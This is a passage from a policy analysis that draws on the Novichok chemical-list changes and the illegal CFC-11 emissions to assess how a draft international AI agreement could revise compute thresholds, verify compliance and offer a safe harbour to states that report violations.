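Changing the lists took much longer. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals, and Russia responded by proposing five. Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council approved the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and declined to adopt Russia's in February. In April, Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia's foreign ministry called the Western proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*.

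In September Russia dropped the most disputed of its five families. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, describes spontaneous applause. Russia could accept the result because it got most of its own proposal and because listing chemicals did not require accusing any country. The OPCW's documents do not call the new entries Novichoks. Kelle describes the agreement as "a temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock" and asks whether it solved the problem of compliance or only masked it.

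The new lists, which covered whole families of chemicals to leave fewer gaps, took effect on 7 June 2020. On 20 August, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories all identified a Novichok. According to McLeish in *Use of novichok agents*, the OPCW reported in October that the agent resembled some of the newly listed ones but was not on the lists.

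The gap mattered little in law, because the general ban applied to the unlisted agent. Within ten days of the OPCW's report, the European Union used a sanctions scheme for chemical weapons to freeze the assets of six Russians and one organisation, and to impose travel bans on the six. Russia said it had found no evidence of a crime.

However, the general ban did not help anyone find either poison before it was used. Governments learned of both because people fell ill. The Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but no member had done so by the time of the Salisbury attack. Britain also did not use the formal procedure for clarifying suspicions.

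### A gas that should have disappeared

Manufacturers once widely used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required every member to end production by 2010, apart from small exempted uses, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, so scientists expected emissions to continue but decline.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012 but only about half as fast since. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the source was probably in the north. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have produced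 part of the effect, and the true rise might have been only half as large. Even so, leaks from old products could not easily explain it, and the researchers suspected new, unreported production.

Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. Stronger evidence came in May 2019, when Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues published an analysis of frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They modelled the winds to work out where polluted air had come from, and found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase, which came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the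 global rise. Nobody could trace the rest with confidence, because many parts of the world had no suitable stations nearby.

The emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and his colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions dropped by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, returning to about the 2008–2012 average.

| Stage | Date | Time since emissions rose |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions begin to rise | about 2013 | – |
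| Scientists publish the global rise | May 2018 | about 5 years |
| Scientists publish a source region | May 2019 | about 6 years |
| Emissions return to about their earlier level | 2019 | about 6 years |
| Scientists publish the decline | February 2021 | about 8 years |

China had increased its inspections and closed illegal producers after the first report, and exposure probably explains much of the fall in emissions, though perhaps not all of it. In eastern China, emissions of two other gases linked to making CFC-11 had started to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, so some factories may have stopped before the first report. The correction was also incomplete, because much of the illegal gas is still inside foam and will leak out over decades. Montzka and his colleagues estimated that the world's stock of CFC-11 in products had grown by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes.

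### Changing the rules without a new ratification

Both treaties separate changes to their basic obligations from changes to technical rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, an ordinary amendment passes if a majority of all members vote for it and none vote against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A change to the lists follows a faster route. The Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the next conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting if it cannot reach consensus.

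An approved change binds every member 180 days after notification, and no state has to ratify it, as the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirmed in the Novichok case. If each step takes its full time and nobody objects, the procedure lasts about a year.

Under the Montreal Protocol's faster route, called an adjustment, members can tighten the timetable for a gas that the treaty already controls. A proposal must circulate six months before the annual meeting. If consensus fails, it can pass with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds all members six months after formal notification, so this procedure also takes at least a year. In 2007, members used it to bring forward the phase-out of a class of gases by ten years. Adding a new group of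 gases requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members agreed to the amendment on HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate, in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019.

A year is a quick response for a treaty with almost two hundred members, but it is a long time to leave a compute threshold unchanged, because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The table shows how large that reduction would be by the end of each delay, at three of the estimated rates of progress.

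| Delay | Length | At 3x a year | At 6x a year | At 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical change in either treaty, without complications | 1 year | 3 times less | 6 times less | 16 times less |
| Novichok proposal to entry into force | 20 months | 6 times less | 20 times less | 100 times less |
| Salisbury attack to entry into force | 27 months | 12 times less | 56 times less | 510 times less |
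| CFC-11 rise to its publication | 5 years | 240 times less | 7,800 times less | a million times less |

The figures in the bottom right should not be taken literally, because nobody expects methods to improve that fast for that long under an agreement that restricts research. But even the upper rows show a serious problem. If methods improve 3x a year, a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP model with about 8 × 10^22 FLOP by the time a treaty change as slow as the Novichok one took effect.

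### A general ban beside the FLOP limits

The draft by Scher and colleagues already combines a broad first article that bans developing superintelligence "by any means" with later articles that set FLOP limits. A state that built superintelligence with a tiny training run would therefore violate the agreement even if it stayed below every limit.

The agreement's broad prohibition is weaker than it looks for anything short of superintelligence. Parties may not engage in activities that materially advance toward superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", and that phrase could limit the ban to activities named in the later articles. For example, using a permitted model to design a better AI doesn't count as a training run. Some of the results might count as restricted research, but a company could dispute that. A rule modelled on the chemical weapons treaty's would forbid any work intended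 to bring superintelligence closer, and the other articles would serve only as examples.

However, purpose is harder to judge in AI than in chemistry. A nerve agent on a former spy's door handle has no permitted purpose, but an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable. The chemical treaty's test of whether amounts fit the stated purpose could help. If a hospital said it was training a model to read X-rays, but used a hundred times the usual compute and data about software engineering, it would have to explain why.

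Disputes about purpose would still be common, and the MIRI draft lets a party attack a project on credible evidence of a violation. It would be safer to let the general ban justify questions, inspections and orders to stop, and to reserve force for clearer breaches. The draft already lets a party request a short-notice inspection on credible information about dangerous AI activities, even if no one has exceeded a FLOP limit, and it allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. The chemical weapons precedent suggests that governments must also be willing to use their right to inspect.

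Under the chemical weapons treaty, a new poison escapes routine checks until members add it to the schedules. The draft avoids this weakness by listing approved training methods, so a new method is forbidden in monitored runs until the technical body approves it. Violators also can't learn from such a list which forbidden methods are worth trying. But the list doesn't cover runs below 10^22 FLOP.

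### Who may revise a threshold

The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency power is far faster than the procedures in either older treaty. It can be used to change FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that must be declared, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change can last beyond the thirty days only if both the United States and China consent.

If members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot agree to list a poison, the general ban still covers it. A compute threshold has no such backup if a two-member council cannot agree to update it, and it gets weaker every month as methods improve. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it would also let a government loosen the limits by refusing its consent and waiting.

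In the Novichok case, Russia could delay a change but not veto it. Its objection in April 2019 delayed the Western proposal by about seven months, but Russia could have lost a vote in November. In the same week, the conference adopted the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19 over the opposition of Russia and China. The risk of losing a vote probably made a compromise more attractive to Russia. Under the MIRI draft, China or the United States could block a change permanently, so neither would have the same reason to compromise.

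The two powers could also misuse the council together, by raising the thresholds or by letting their own companies exceed them under the draft's exemptions for activities the technical body considers safe. The council can amend the agreement without a vote by the other parties, whose recommendations are not binding. A country that disliked the new terms could leave, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters.

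Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that an agreement adapts fastest when few states have to approve a change. They add that the United States and China would dominate any agreement on AI in practice, and that the council could admit other members. The argument about speed has some force, since a state as small as Burundi could delay a change to the chemical lists. But it supports a small council only for urgent decisions to tighten a limit, because relaxing one isn't urgent.

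The agreement could therefore make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen one. A tighter threshold recommended by the technical body would take effect after thirty days unless both founding members rejected it. In thirty days, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9 per cent if efficiency improves 3x a year, and by about 20 per cent if it improves 16x a year. A looser threshold would need the consent of both founding members and, say, two thirds of the other parties.

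Either founding member might then fear that the technical body would side with its rival and tighten limits to hurt the member's own companies. The parties could reduce that risk by capping how far a threshold may fall in one year and by requiring the body to publish the test results behind each recommendation. In the chemical and ozone treaties, the United States and China both accepted that technical changes may bind them against their will. Accepting this for AI would be a much larger concession, because their power depends more on AI than on nerve agents or the chemicals used to make foam.

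The MIRI draft also provides for a review conference every three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall 27-fold between two conferences. Scher and colleagues suggest that the interval may need to be shorter, but even annual conferences would be too slow to keep a threshold current. Conferences would be more useful for questions that change more slowly, such as whether the agreement should also limit how people run existing models.

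### Outside evidence and a way back

The scientists who found the CFC-11 did not need China's permission to measure the air. They found a mismatch between the total that countries reported and a total measured independently. Comparing chip shipments with the register would work the same way. The ozone case also shows why such systems should exist before anyone suspects a violation. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma were already operating when the emissions rose, so researchers could compare the years before and after.

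It also helped that the United States, South Korea and Japan each ran some of the stations, and that researchers from several countries analysed the data. In the Salisbury case, the OPCW's own samples gave other governments a reason to believe Britain about the chemical, though not necessarily about who had used it. Under the MIRI draft, a third country would have more reason to believe an accusation by the United States or China if scientists from other countries could check the data.

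The Montreal Protocol also makes it relatively safe to admit a violation. A member that expects to miss a deadline can report itself to a committee, which works out a plan for it to comply. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline for industrialised countries. Foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. Developing countries receive money from a special fund, which in 1999 approved $150 million to close China's CFC factories.

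The illegal production after 2012 shows a limit of this approach. The fund paid to close known factories, but new ones could open wherever the gas was still cheaper than its substitutes. Inspections need to accompany such payments and continue after the last known factory has closed. Even so, a government that has received help has more reason to act against private violators than one that expects only punishment.

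The MIRI draft requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to halt and report it, but offers little protection to parties that do. Another provision presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, the most serious charge in the agreement and one that can justify an attack. A government that found an illegal run at one of its own companies might therefore prefer to end it without reporting it.

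A safe harbour would remove much of that temptation. If a government promptly reported a run, stopped it and gave inspectors the code and the trained model, the others would promise not to use force or sanctions over it. The technical body could then help the country improve its domestic checks. A dishonest government might abuse the rule by reporting a run only after it had copied the model, so the promise should not cover runs the government itself had ordered.

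### Where the comparison fails

CFC-11 stays in the air for about half a century and spreads around the world, so scientists can measure a violation long after it happens and far from its source. AI training leaves no comparable trace. Its electricity use and heat are hard to distinguish from those of other computing and stop when the run ends.

Slow detection was also less dangerous for the ozone layer than it would be for an AGI agreement. Illegal CFC-11 emissions went on for about six years, and their main effect will probably be a modest delay in the ozone layer's recovery. An AI violator, however, needs to succeed only once. If detection took as long as it did for CFC-11, even one undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would have time to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

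The rewards for cheating differ even more. A foam maker that used CFC-11 saved some money on materials, whereas a government might believe that AGI is worth ten times what it would lose if caught. Under the deterrence formula used earlier, deterring that government requires a 91 per cent chance of stopping it. If a violator would lose ten times what it stands to gain, a 9 per cent chance is enough.

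The violators in the CFC-11 case were also companies that their own government could shut down once it had a reason to. This case most closely resembles a private laboratory breaking an AGI agreement in a country that wants to comply with it. The Novichok cases are a better guide to a state that cheats deliberately. Western governments blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack and expelled more than a hundred of its diplomats. The Convention's members then extended the lists of controlled chemicals with Russia's consent, but neither response prevented the poisoning of Navalny.
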